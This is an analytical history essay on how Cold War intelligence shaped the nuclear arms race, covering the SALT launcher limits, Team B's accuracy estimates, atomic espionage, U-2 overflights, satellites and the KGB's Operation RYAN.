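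The argument for MIRVs was sound if Soviet defences were going to spread, and the forecasts made that look likely. But the United States kept installing MIRVs after the danger had passed. A 1972 treaty restricted missile defences, and a 1974 protocol limited each side to one site with 100 launchers. Even if all 100 interceptors hit their targets, 900 of 1,000 single-warhead missiles would still get through. The United States finished putting three warheads on each of its newest Minuteman missiles in the mid-1970s. Planners may have wanted insurance in case the treaty collapsed, but MIRVs also let them cover many more targets without buying more missiles. Intelligence about Soviet defences probably helped start the programme, but it cannot explain why the United States continued it after the treaty.

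### Why the 1972 limits counted launchers

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969. Herman argues that they could not have started without satellites, since American negotiators needed to know what the Soviet Union had before they could propose a limit on it. Because Moscow would not accept inspectors, American intelligence officials also had to persuade Congress that they could detect cheating from outside the country. The Soviet Union could check American compliance with its own satellites and by intercepting signals from American missile tests.

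The agreements of May 1972 restricted missile defences and froze the number of ICBM and submarine launchers, which satellites could see. Satellites could not see spare missiles stored in warehouses or the warheads inside a nose cone. The drawback of limiting launchers was that a silo counted as one whether its missile carried one warhead or ten.

Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of checking compliance, or to defeat them by deliberate concealment. The phrase was a way to avoid mentioning spy satellites, which Washington did not officially admit having until 1978. According to Herman, this was the first time states had accepted one another's intelligence collection as legitimate and agreed not to defend themselves against it.

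It is less clear that the freeze reduced the number of missiles. The United States had stopped adding launchers in 1967, and the Soviet Union was no longer starting new ICBM silos by the time the agreement took shape. Each side may simply have promised not to build what it no longer wanted. The promise was still of some use, because American planners no longer had to prepare for another thousand Soviet silos. The limit on missile defences probably prevented more building, though the forecast of 7,000 Soviet launchers is a poor estimate of how much.

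### From launchers to warheads

The Soviet records published in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) show what happened next. The warhead figures for 1972 and 1990 in this table follow from the paper's list of missiles. They leave out the oldest types and count as one any cluster of warheads that could not be aimed separately.

| Soviet ICBM force | Launchers | Separately aimed warheads |
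|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1,293 | 1,293 |
| 1978–79 | About 1,400 | More than 3,000 on the MIRVed missiles alone |
| 1990 | 1,398 | About 6,300 |

The number of launchers hardly changed after 1976, but the number of warheads kept rising as the Soviet Union replaced old missiles with ones that carried four, six, eight or ten each.

The United States was the first to deploy MIRVs, starting in 1970, and by the mid-1970s its roughly 1,000 ICBMs carried about 2,200 warheads. By Garthoff's totals, which include submarines and bombers, the United States had 9,200 warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000 in 1980, and 12,700 to 10,700 in 1990. The Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBMs in 1969 and in total missiles and bombers in 1973, but it never caught up in warheads.

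American missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) were already in service when the two sides signed SALT I in 1972, and Soviet leaders decided to build their own after a bitter internal debate that had begun in the late 1960s. The agreement therefore did not cause this competition, but it allowed it to continue. Because it limited launchers rather than warheads, each side could add thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement or building new silos.

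The negotiators of a second agreement, in 1979, did try to limit warheads and the weight missiles could carry. They could do so because intercepted test signals had by then made both measurable. The limits were loose, and the totals kept rising.

Podvig doubts that treaties did much to restrain the Soviet programme. The documents show a plan, made in about 1970, for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and no increase after that. The military bought three different MIRVed missiles largely to keep rival design bureaus happy. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy, similarly found that the needs of the arms industry drove the size of the Soviet build-up, although Moscow also responded to American technological advances. If that is right, better American knowledge could not have changed the number of Soviet missiles much.

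### Team B reads the same evidence

By 1976 the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Several hard-line members of the president's intelligence advisory board thought the CIA was underrating the danger, and proposed that a group of sceptical outsiders study the same secret evidence and write a competing estimate. William Colby, the director of the CIA, rejected the proposal, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it. The outsiders, known as Team B, worked in three panels that studied Soviet missile accuracy, air defences and objectives.

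The panel on objectives accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It argued that American analysts saw deterrence as an alternative to being able to fight a nuclear war, while Soviet leaders saw the two as going together and might seriously believe that they could fight such a war and win (republished by the National Institute for Public Policy, 2025).

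Team B had a point about mirror-imaging, which explains the low forecasts of the 1960s rather well. Even Garthoff, one of Team B's harshest critics, blames it for another set of low forecasts. The Soviet Union built 709 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but in early 1960 the agencies had expected it to stop at 250, because Americans thought of Europe as a secondary theatre.

But Team B's own forecasts were much too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. It predicted a mobile missile defence system that never appeared. It found no evidence that Soviet engineers had a new way to detect submarines without listening for them, and treated that as ominous. It also dismissed the idea that the civilian economy might hold back military spending. Soviet leaders had just slowed the growth of that spending, and they kept it slow for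 nine years.

The most important mistake concerned accuracy, which analysts measure by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads will land.

| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| First MIRVed missiles, from 1974 | 470 metres, then about 400 after Team B | 650–700 metres |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |

The agencies had overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles even before Team B, which pushed their estimates further in the wrong direction. Podvig notes that the Soviet tests of the improved missiles covered only about 6,300 kilometres, while in a real attack the missiles would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000. They would therefore probably have been less accurate in a war than the test records suggest.

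A few hundred metres make a great difference to an attack on silos. Suppose that a warhead destroys any silo within 300 metres of where it lands, that the attacker aims two at each silo, and that every missile works. The chance that a silo survives both is

0.5^(2 × (300 ÷ accuracy)²).

With an accuracy of 250 metres, about 14% of silos survive, compared with about 46% at 400 metres. Out of 1,000 Minutemen, that leaves roughly 140 or 460 missiles to retaliate with. The 300 metres is an illustrative assumption, but it gives results close to the estimates that alarmed Washington. In 1981 the agencies estimated that such an attack would already destroy 75 to 80% of the silos it was aimed at, rising to about 90% by the middle of the decade. By Podvig's calculation, in 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the level the agencies estimated for 1981.

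Americans called the supposed danger to their Minuteman missiles the "window of vulnerability". It helped win support for a new ICBM, the MX, for a more accurate submarine missile and eventually for President Reagan's missile defence programme. These programmes also had other causes, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American submarines and bombers could have devastated the Soviet Union without a single Minuteman, so it is doubtful that the window would have been useful to Moscow if it had existed. Still, this is a fairly clear case of an intelligence error feeding the arms race, even though American analysts knew almost exactly how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

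Garthoff and Podvig disagree about how much Team B contributed to the error. Garthoff thinks that its direct effect on the estimates was small and that new evidence did more to change them. Podvig gives Team B more influence, but he also describes a mistake that had little to do with it. When the Soviet Union began testing improved missiles in October 1977, American analysts apparently mistook them for a new generation not expected until the 1980s and assumed they were as accurate as that generation was forecast to be.

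Later evidence mostly contradicts Team B on Soviet intentions. The records show heavy spending on stronger silos, radiation-resistant electronics, mobile missiles and early warning, all of which help a country to retaliate. Soviet engineers were also developing a guided warhead that would have been far more accurate, but the leadership did not deploy it. According to the History News Network, researchers after the Cold War concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how deterred Soviet leaders felt.

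The evidence on Soviet intentions is weaker than the evidence on missile accuracy, because Podvig relies heavily on the papers of one Soviet official and because a government that expected to fight a long nuclear war would also want its missiles to survive. But even if a Soviet leader did hope to disarm the United States, he did not have the missiles to do it.

### How open was the later race?

Herman concludes that the arms race began in extreme secrecy but was eventually "conducted relatively openly" between well-informed rivals. He compares it to the races before 1914 and 1939. He adds that once it had satellites, Washington never again had to wonder whether it faced hundreds of Soviet ICBMs or hardly any.

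Herman is right about the numbers, and right that there was no repeat of the panic over Sputnik. But the window of vulnerability resembled the missile gap in most other ways. Analysts overestimated something they could not measure, politicians repeated the estimate, and the United States bought weapons in response. The later alarm also lasted for years.

Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, goes further than Herman and argues that satellites eased tensions and prepared the way for détente, the thaw of the early 1970s. Satellites may well have been necessary for détente, since there would have been no SALT without them. But they were still working and improving when détente collapsed a few years later. Muszyński-Sulima also says little about the Soviet side, because most Russian records are still secret.

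The available evidence suggests that Moscow was less well informed than Herman's phrase implies. It had always been able to count American missiles from published sources, but Garthoff finds signs that Soviet intelligence considerably exaggerated how ready the West was to start a war. Herman's comparison with 1914 and 1939 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the countries that went to war then knew a good deal about each other's forces.

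The openness also made the observed side's missiles easier to target, because the other side knew where the silos were. As American missiles became more accurate, the Soviet Union began to put its own on trucks and trains. It deployed its first road-mobile ICBM in 1985. In 1988, the CIA forecast that mobile launchers would make up well over half of the Soviet intercontinental force by the late 1990s.

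Satellites could not reliably count missiles that moved about and spent much of their time under cover. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles therefore let each side demand a display at the other's bases up to six times a year. Within six hours of a request, the host had to slide open the roofs of its missile shelters, move the launchers outside and leave them there for twelve hours for the other side's satellites to photograph.

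## When did the spying itself feed the race?

American reconnaissance flights and the Soviet theft of atomic secrets affected the arms race regardless of what either side learned about the other's strength. The Soviet Union was trying to shoot down American aircraft photographing it thirty years before it agreed to roll out its launchers so that American satellites could observe them.

### What Soviet agents took

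The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs. The two most valuable Soviet spies in the project were physicists. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had taken refuge in Britain, came to America with the British team. Theodore Hall, an American, offered the Soviets his services in 1944, when he was 19. They separately gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction.

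A simpler bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but it needs a lot of uranium-235, which is very hard to separate from ordinary uranium. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's best ore. The poorer ore left to the Soviet Union was good enough for making plutonium in a reactor, so the stolen plutonium bomb design helped the Soviets work around the shortage of good ore. Because the design came from two sources, it was also less likely that the Americans had planted it.

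Altogether the spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including information on how to separate uranium. Moscow also got some of its guidance from a public source, the Smyth Report. The American government published this official account of the Manhattan Project in August 1945, and it showed Soviet engineers which problems they would have to solve.

The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the one the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki.

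### How much time did the theft save?

In 1951 the congressional committee on atomic energy estimated that spying had saved the Soviet bomb program at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which implies a saving of two or three years. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, doubts whether it saved any time, since Soviet scientists had to check everything the spies supplied.

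Soviet scientists also had their own bomb design, which was lighter and more powerful than the American one, and they tested it in 1951. This is the best evidence that the Soviet Union would soon have built a bomb without the stolen American design. But by 1951 the scientists had learned from the 1949 test of the stolen design, so without it their own might have taken longer.

The need to produce plutonium also limited how much time the theft could save. Soviet engineers had to find uranium, build reactors and extract the plutonium before they could test any design, and having the American design did not speed that up. But checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one. Copying a proven design also made the first test much less likely to fail, and the project's leaders had reason to fear for their lives if it did. A saving of one to three years seems more likely than none.

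Herman and colleagues note that the test came two years before the West expected it. The theft may have saved the Soviets about that much time, so Western analysts may have judged Soviet science fairly well but got the date wrong because they did not know how much help it had. The surprise led President Truman to approve, within months, a large expansion of nuclear production and work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon.

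A Soviet test in 1951 would probably have produced a similar American reaction, in which case the theft brought forward a stage of the arms race that was coming anyway. The timing may still have mattered a great deal, because early in 1950 Stalin agreed to a North Korean invasion of the South he had previously refused to support. The resulting war more than tripled American military spending. Having the bomb may have made Stalin bolder, but the communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea also gave him reasons to change his mind.

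### Fuchs and the hydrogen bomb

Fuchs confessed to a British investigator on 24 January 1950. On 31 January, Truman announced that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb. The police arrested Fuchs on 2 February. The confession preceded Truman's announcement but came too late to explain most of the advice he received, because his advisers had been arguing about the bomb since the Soviet test.

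Fuchs's exposure as a spy had more effect on what followed. He had attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in 1946. In mid-February 1950 Herbert Loper, a general who worked on atomic weapons at the Pentagon, reasoned that the Soviet Union might have started work on the hydrogen bomb as early as the Americans had and might already be producing it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for an all-out programme, and Truman approved one on 10 March.

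Loper's worst-case estimate was badly wrong. The design that Fuchs knew did not work. American scientists found one that worked in 1951, nearly five years after he had left Los Alamos. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb of that kind in November 1955, three years after the United States. Fuchs's spying had helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb, and news of it helped persuade the United States to speed up work on a hydrogen bomb, which the Soviet Union was still far from having.

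Fuchs also damaged trust between allies. The United States, Britain and Canada had been discussing closer nuclear cooperation, and his arrest helped end the talks. Britain went on building its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Herman suggests that the case may have contributed to the hard line of NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper that called for a large American build-up. The case probably helped the paper's supporters, but the Korean War did much more to get the build-up funded.

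### Flights along and across the border

Western listening stations could pick up many Soviet military transmissions from hundreds of miles away, but higher-frequency signals did not carry much beyond the horizon, so aircraft had to fly close to record them. Some crews also tried to provoke a response, because Soviet air defences revealed more when they were busy. Herman quotes an American account of flying straight at the Soviet naval base at Sevastopol "to tickle the Soviets a little", then turning away and listening to the reaction. The method worked best if the defenders thought, at least for a few minutes, that the aircraft might be attacking.

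The United States lost more than 20 aircraft to fire from the Soviet Union and its allies between 1947 and 1960, according to a figure Herman takes from the journalist Paul Lashmar. Twelve were reportedly collecting signals. Other counts differ on the total and on how many of the aircraft were spying. In 1952 a Swedish intelligence aircraft was shot down over the Baltic, and so was the flying boat that went to rescue its crew. In September 1958 Soviet fighters shot down an American EC-130 that had crossed from Turkey into Soviet Armenia. Six of the men on board died, and the other 11 were never heard from again.

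Strategic Air Command also flew aircraft deep into the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, apparently without proper authority and partly to put political pressure on Moscow. The United States released nearly 500 unmanned balloons to drift across the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower gave the U-2 flights that followed to the CIA because he and his scientific advisers feared that losing a military aircraft deep in Soviet territory could lead to war, according to Pedlow and Welzenbach in *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance*. He also wanted foreign pilots, whom Washington could more easily disown, but too few completed the training.

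The Soviet Union did nothing comparable over the United States. When Eisenhower learned in July 1956 that Soviet radar had tracked the first U-2s, he said that if the Soviets flew such missions over America, "the reaction would be drastic".

In *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*, published in American Heritage, Khrushchev's son Sergei writes that his father worried most that the plane could carry an atomic bomb. The aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev assured him that anything able to fly so high must be too light to lift more than a camera. But Khrushchev did not want the West taking photographs either. According to Sergei, he had rejected Open Skies because he feared that the West might be tempted to attack if it saw how weak the Soviet Union was.

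Sergei's account is a loyal son's recollection, and it differs from Mastny's view that Khrushchev was protecting a closed society, although the two motives are compatible. If Sergei is right, the photographs that reassured Washington alarmed Moscow because they were accurate.

### What Moscow built in response

After the first U-2 flights, Khrushchev summoned the leading designers of fighters and anti-aircraft missiles and asked what they could do. They asked for three or four years. In the meantime, Soviet pilots practised diving to gain speed and then zooming upwards, but they could barely control their aircraft at the top of the climb. U-2 pilots saw some of the fighters fall away towards the ground.

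Orlov's *The U-2 Program* gives the view of a retired Soviet air defence colonel who took part in these events. By 1959 air defence units were receiving radars that could follow aircraft above 66,000 feet, a new high-altitude fighter, and the S-75 missile (called the SA-2 by Americans), which could reach about 82,000 feet.

The U-2 explains only part of this. Soviet engineers had started work on the S-75 in 1953, before the CIA had any U-2s, and a forerunner of the new fighter flew in May 1956. The Soviet Union faced a huge American bomber force and would have spent heavily on air defence without any overflights. The same radars and missiles also had to stop bombers, so a rouble figure for the response to the U-2 would mean little.

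The flights probably influenced how urgently the Soviet Union built these weapons and how high it wanted them to reach. They also left air defence commanders with an embarrassing failure to explain. Orlov recalls Kremlin leaders complaining by telephone in 1960 that air defence got "everything it needs" and still could not shoot down a slow aircraft.

### Why Eisenhower stopped the flights

On 1 March 1958 a U-2 photographed the Soviet Far East. Moscow protested four days later, and on 7 March Eisenhower ordered the flights to stop. They did not resume over Soviet territory until July 1959. During those 16 months the missile gap became a major political issue, and the US government badly needed to know whether the Soviet Union was deploying ICBMs.

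Eisenhower's reasons were mostly diplomatic, according to the CIA's official U-2 history (1992). In the summer and autumn of 1958 he was trying to start talks on a nuclear test ban and on ways to prevent surprise attacks. In November Khrushchev threatened Western rights in Berlin, and Eisenhower did not want to provoke him further.

The Air Force had also made Eisenhower distrust promises about secret flights. In July 1958 it launched a few high-altitude balloons after assuring him that the Soviets were unlikely to detect them. Against his orders, it had fitted the balloons with timers that would bring them down. A technician forgot to reset the timers after weather delayed the launch, and one balloon came down in Poland. Eisenhower cancelled the project and ordered that "every cent" for crossing the Iron Curtain be impounded.

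In February 1959 Eisenhower's defence secretary and senior military advisers asked him to resume the U-2 flights. They argued that Senator Symington and other critics would believe only photographs. Eisenhower replied that reconnaissance satellites were coming along nicely. His advisers objected that the satellites might be two years away, but he said this did not matter because the Soviet Union could not build a first-strike missile force in the near future. In April he tentatively approved several flights, then withdrew permission the next day, saying there was "no hope for the future" without progress in negotiations.

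Eisenhower was right about the Soviet missile force, and satellites did begin returning film about 18 months later. But halting U-2 flights over the Soviet Union left the United States largely unable to check Khrushchev's boasts, and both sides of the American argument used even a nine-month pause in Soviet ICBM tests as evidence. The CIA correctly thought the missile was having problems, while the Air Force assumed it was ready.

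A few more flights would probably not have settled the matter. The four successful missions between July 1959 and April 1960 photographed 13.6% of the land suitable for long-range missiles, or about 3.4% each. At that rate,

50 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 15

missions would have been needed to cover half of it. That is only a rough guide, since planners could have chosen different routes, but it suggests that Eisenhower would have had to accept a long series of protests and growing risks to get an answer.

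### May Day 1960

The risks had been growing from the start. When Allen Dulles asked in July 1956 whether it was wise to send the first missions over Moscow and Leningrad, Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 project, answered that "the first is the safest". He expected the U-2 to fly safely over the Soviet Union for about two years. In March 1960, nearly four years after the first mission, Air Force experts judged that the Soviet SA-2 missile had a high probability of hitting an aircraft at 70,000 feet if its crews had enough warning.

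Eisenhower knew that a failed flight could hurt him at the coming Paris summit. In February 1960 he told advisers that his great asset there was his reputation for honesty, and that the Soviets could put a captured aircraft on display in Moscow. He still allowed a flight on 9 April. Soviet radar tracked it for hours, but the Soviet government did not protest. His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, later said the lack of protest was "virtually inviting us to repeat the sortie".

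Washington took the Soviet silence about the flights as permission, but according to Sergei Khrushchev, his father kept quiet because he did not want to give the Americans the satisfaction of hearing him beg. He had not mentioned the flights when he visited Eisenhower in 1959 either. After the April flight, Orlov served on a commission that investigated the failure to stop it. Officers were punished, and the air defence staff mapped likely routes to prepare for future flights.

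Bad weather delayed that flight until 1 May, the last day Eisenhower had allowed. It was also a major Soviet holiday, and so few other aircraft were flying that radar crews could easily follow the U-2. Its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was attempting the first U-2 flight across the entire Soviet Union. Khrushchev and his colleagues saw an intrusion on that date, two weeks before the summit, as a deliberate provocation.

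Soviet commanders ordered the pilot of an unarmed fighter to ram the U-2, but he flew past without seeing it. A missile then exploded behind the U-2 near Sverdlovsk. Its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, parachuted to the ground, while confused missile crews kept firing and killed a Soviet pilot. Sergei Khrushchev blames this on ground staff forgetting to change the fighters' identification codes from April's to May's before the May Day holiday.

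The US government said that a weather aircraft had strayed off course. Khrushchev waited several days before revealing that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody. Eisenhower then took responsibility. When the summit opened in Paris on 16 May, Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower said the overflights would not resume but refused to apologise, and the meeting collapsed.

Disarmament was to have been the main subject of the May 1960 Paris summit, according to the Eisenhower Library's *U-2 Spy Plane Incident*. A test ban was the most promising item, because negotiators had narrowed their differences on it that spring. After the summit collapsed, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not sign even a partial ban until 1963. But when the summit began they still had not agreed on inspections, and the two sides were far apart on Berlin, so it might have failed even if the Soviets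 had not shot down Powers's U-2.

In 1969 Khrushchev reportedly told an American doctor that he had never again been in full control after the U-2 was shot down, because the incident had strengthened colleagues who trusted only military power. He had been out of office for five years by then and had good reason to blame outside events. The claim is still plausible, since in January 1960 he had announced a cut of 1.2 million men in the armed forces, and the U-2 flight gave opponents of the cut an obvious argument.

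Eisenhower stopped the flights over Soviet territory but let flights around it continue. On 1 July, Soviet fighters shot down an Air Force RB-47 near the Kola Peninsula, over what Washington said were international waters.

### Why satellites were easier to tolerate

Corona satellites began photographing the Soviet Union less than four months after Soviet forces shot down Powers's U-2, and Moscow did not break up another summit over them. Taken together, the satellite photographs were just as revealing as the U-2's, so Moscow must have reacted differently mostly because of how the United States obtained them.

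The Soviet Union established that satellites could pass over other countries when it launched Sputnik without asking anyone's permission and no government seriously objected. Within days of the launch, Donald Quarles, then deputy defence secretary, told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a good turn. At the Paris summit, Khrushchev said his complaint was about aircraft and that other countries were free to photograph the Soviet Union from satellites.

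Satellites were also less provocative than spy planes for practical reasons. In 1960 the Soviet Union could not shoot a satellite down, and it had little to gain by publicizing that. A satellite also had no pilot who could be killed or put on trial, and it followed a predictable orbit. Radar crews did not have to decide within minutes whether a satellite was the first bomber of an attack.

Despite Khrushchev's remark, the Soviet Union did not consistently accept spying from space. In 1962 Moscow proposed at the United Nations that it be made illegal. It dropped the demand in 1963, after it had begun operating its own photographic satellites. The Soviet Union had been unable to match American aerial reconnaissance, but both countries could use satellites, so a ban would now have deprived Moscow of intelligence too.

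The United States and the Soviet Union were already leaving each other's spy satellites alone when they formally agreed to do so in the 1972 treaties. Herman's essay in the Schaefer collection treats this agreement as a remarkable exception to the alarm that spying usually caused.

### Did spying make the two sides enemies?

Herman concludes that the flights and the agents reinforced each side's hostile picture of the other but did not create it. The order of events supports him, since the two sides had quarrelled over eastern Europe and Berlin, and fought each other in Korea, before the first U-2 crossed the border. Western governments formed their view of the Soviet Union mainly from what it did in public.

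Spying could still reinforce distrust, particularly among people whose job was to judge the other side. An American diplomat who had served in Moscow admitted that it was hard to keep the constant surveillance from affecting his view of the country. In 1971 Britain expelled 105 Soviet intelligence officers posing as diplomats and other officials, and relations froze for some time. A British review the following year counted more than 800 known or suspected Soviet intelligence officers under official cover elsewhere in Europe and predicted that Moscow would use more agents of influence. Herman thinks the fear of espionage and secret political action was the most pervasive effect of intelligence on Cold War psychology.

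His conclusion is also about the images the rivals had of each other, and an arms race can speed up without any change in those. Stalin already regarded the United States as an enemy when Fuchs and Hall helped him get a bomb sooner. The Fuchs case made an all-out hydrogen bomb programme look more urgent, but Truman already distrusted Stalin by then.

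## What was Operation RYAN, and did it make 1983 more dangerous?

Operation RYAN was a Soviet intelligence programme that looked for signs of a coming Western nuclear attack, though no Western government was planning one. The name is an acronym of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, the KGB chief who became Soviet leader late in 1982, gave his officers the task in 1981, and the KGB was still writing reports for it a decade later.

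RYAN probably added to the nervousness in Moscow in 1983, but most of the tension that year had other causes. Many accounts blame RYAN for bringing the superpowers close to war that November, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer and some Soviet forces went on alert. But the alert began several days before the exercise.

### What Andropov wanted

*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, traces RYAN to 1979, when the KGB asked one of its research institutes for new ways to get early warning. Ronald Reagan was not yet president. The paper's evidence comes largely from the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which helped the KGB with the programme.

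Andropov described the task to KGB officers on 25 March 1981 and again on 25 May, with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in the audience. They were "not to miss the real risk of the outbreak of war". The National Security Archive (2018) published both speeches from KGB files in Ukraine. Until then, historians had relied mainly on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British. The May text confirms his account of that meeting, although it does not use the name RYAN. But Gordievsky made RYAN sound like the only item on the agenda, whereas the officers discussed many kinds of unwelcome surprise, including economic trouble.

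In the March speech Andropov called Western spying an "integral part" of the preparations for war. He reasoned that a nuclear attacker wants to disable as many vital targets as possible in one strike, so whichever side knew more about the other would gain the advantage "long before the missiles hit the target". Andropov was expressing the alarm that Herman thought intelligence collection caused in the countries being spied on.

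Memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 also influenced him and, according to the CIA (1997), shaped both RYAN and Moscow's wider sense of threat.

It is less clear that Andropov expected an attack soon. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, that the United States "is preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to make Moscow give way without a fight, and added, "Maybe I am wrong." But Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that Andropov was probably the only leader he had served who believed a surprise attack could come at any moment.

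### Blood banks and cattle

On 17 February 1983 the KGB sent its London station a directive that also went to stations in other Western countries, Japan and parts of the Third World. Officers were to watch continually for any decision to use nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, and for immediate preparations to do so. The directive came with seven immediate tasks and 13 longer-term ones. Officers had to find out where government leaders would go in a war, how much blood the blood banks held, and what church leaders and bankers were doing. They had to report on the most urgent matters at least every two weeks.

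The directive warned that an attack might come "under the guise of maneuvers, training, etc." It also said that early warning would give the Soviet Union time for "retaliatory measures". The National Security Archive and Fischer both take this phrase to mean striking first, since the measures would have to come before any missile landed.

Gordievsky published the directive, but only one page is in the original Russian and the rest is in English translation. Other evidence supports it. For example, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's deputy chairman, told the East Germans in October 1983 that some KGB officers abroad had assignments on which they had to report every two weeks.

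The full catalogue of warning signs dates from November 1984 and lists 292 signs across politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Some were sensible, such as orders to deploy nuclear weapons, large airlifts of troops, and activity around the two aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. Others were much weaker, such as activity in the White House parking lot and the treatment of important papers at the US National Archives. The mass slaughter of cattle was on the list because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, would have prepared for war that way.

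In *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, Markus Wolf (1984), the head of East German foreign intelligence, recorded a visit from the KGB general Lev Shapkin. Shapkin told him that the KGB had set aside 300 posts for RYAN, 50 of them in a division founded that July. Two people were to be on duty around the clock to monitor the signs.

The KGB would have preferred to steal a document that recorded a Western decision to attack, or to hear of one from an agent. It watched blood banks and parking lots because it had nobody close enough to the people who would make that decision. The Eastern services did have good sources inside NATO headquarters, including Rainer Rupp, an East German agent with the highest level of NATO clearance. The services knew NATO's alert procedures in detail, but this did not reassure them. NATO had designed those procedures to detect a Warsaw Pact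 attack in time to mount a defence, but the KGB decided that they could also be used to launch an attack.

### A score of 45

In a 1990 review of the episode, the U.S. President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a Soviet computer model. The model was meant to compare Soviet and American strength and to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified.

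*The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) summarises how Operation RYAN worked. Military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 military, political and economic factors and weighted each one. A model used the weighted factors to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power. By 1984 that figure had fallen to 45%.

A score of this kind depends heavily on the weights. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the Soviet Union had 90% of American military strength and 25% of American economic strength. If the two count equally, the score is

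0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 25 = 57.5.

If the economy counts for 70% of the total, it is

0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 25 = 44.5.

The score falls by 13 points although neither country has changed. A low score also does not show what the stronger side intends. It is a warning of war only if one assumes that a country with a big enough lead will attack.

How much Soviet leaders relied on the model is also doubtful. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's statement that they were "highly dependent" on it, but Jones and colleagues think the board's information probably came from Gordievsky. Colom Piella's *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (2024), a Spanish study based on the Stasi files, argues that Gordievsky confused a Defence Ministry model that measured the balance of power with a different one that the KGB was trying to build to process RYAN's warning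 signs.

The Stasi files cannot prove that there were two systems, but they show that the KGB had trouble with its computers. In August 1984 Shapkin warned the East Germans that, in Soviet experience, such projects risked never being implemented. Two years later, several analysts still thought RYAN's system could not support decisions. The 45% figure is probably good evidence of what some Soviet specialists calculated but weak evidence of what frightened their leaders.

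### How the search could mislead

The February directive instructed KGB stations to uncover Western plans for an attack, not to find out whether such plans existed. Officers then looked for signs that fitted, and almost any large government produces some signs like that every week.

Many of the officers did not believe in the threat. Gordievsky later said that the London station ignored the requests until its officers realised Moscow was serious, and that in the summer of 1983 it sent some reports that may have fed the alarm. Officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Passing on a rumour about blood donors met that requirement and gave an officer who had found nothing else something to show for the fortnight.

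Headquarters could then receive worrying reports from several capitals at once, which might look like independent confirmation even though they all responded to the same request from Moscow. According to Gordievsky, the reports alarmed headquarters, which demanded more, in what he called "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment".

It was also hard to see what evidence could have disproved the fear. Shapkin told the East Germans that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always ready for action, so an attack might not produce all the signs on the list. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no indication that the KGB had ranked the signs by importance or decided how many would mean war.

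A simple calculation shows how much then depended on what an analyst believed at the start. Suppose that a certain pattern of signs would appear before nine out of ten real attacks, and also in one out of ten ordinary months, because exercises produce the same signs. Once the pattern has appeared, the chance that an attack is coming is

(0.9 × p) ÷ (0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p)),

where p is the chance the analyst gave it before looking. These figures are invented, but the results differ enormously.

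| Chance of an attack before looking | Chance after seeing the signs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |

An analyst who thinks an attack very unlikely can see every expected sign of one and stay calm, while an analyst who already half expects an attack can reasonably conclude from the same signs that war is as likely as not. Better spying would help only if it found a sign that an attack would produce and an exercise would not.

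The KGB was aware of part of this problem. In Wolf's note, Shapkin worries about being deceived by a large number of signs and wants to shorten the list to those essential to an attack. The National Security Archive's 2018 posting presents these remarks as Wolf's own scepticism, but Wolf attributes them to Shapkin. The attribution matters because it means someone fairly senior in the KGB had doubts about the method.

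RYAN did not always produce alarm. The monthly summaries that survive, from August 1986 to April 1989, are calm. The summary covering NATO's 1987 Able Archer exercise noted that the alliance had only "simulated" the move from peace to war. Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, said the reports amounted to regular statements that nobody intended to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. Mikhail Gorbachev was in power when the surviving summaries were written, and relations were improving, so officers may have been writing what a calmer leadership expected to read. Nobody has found the reports from November 1983.

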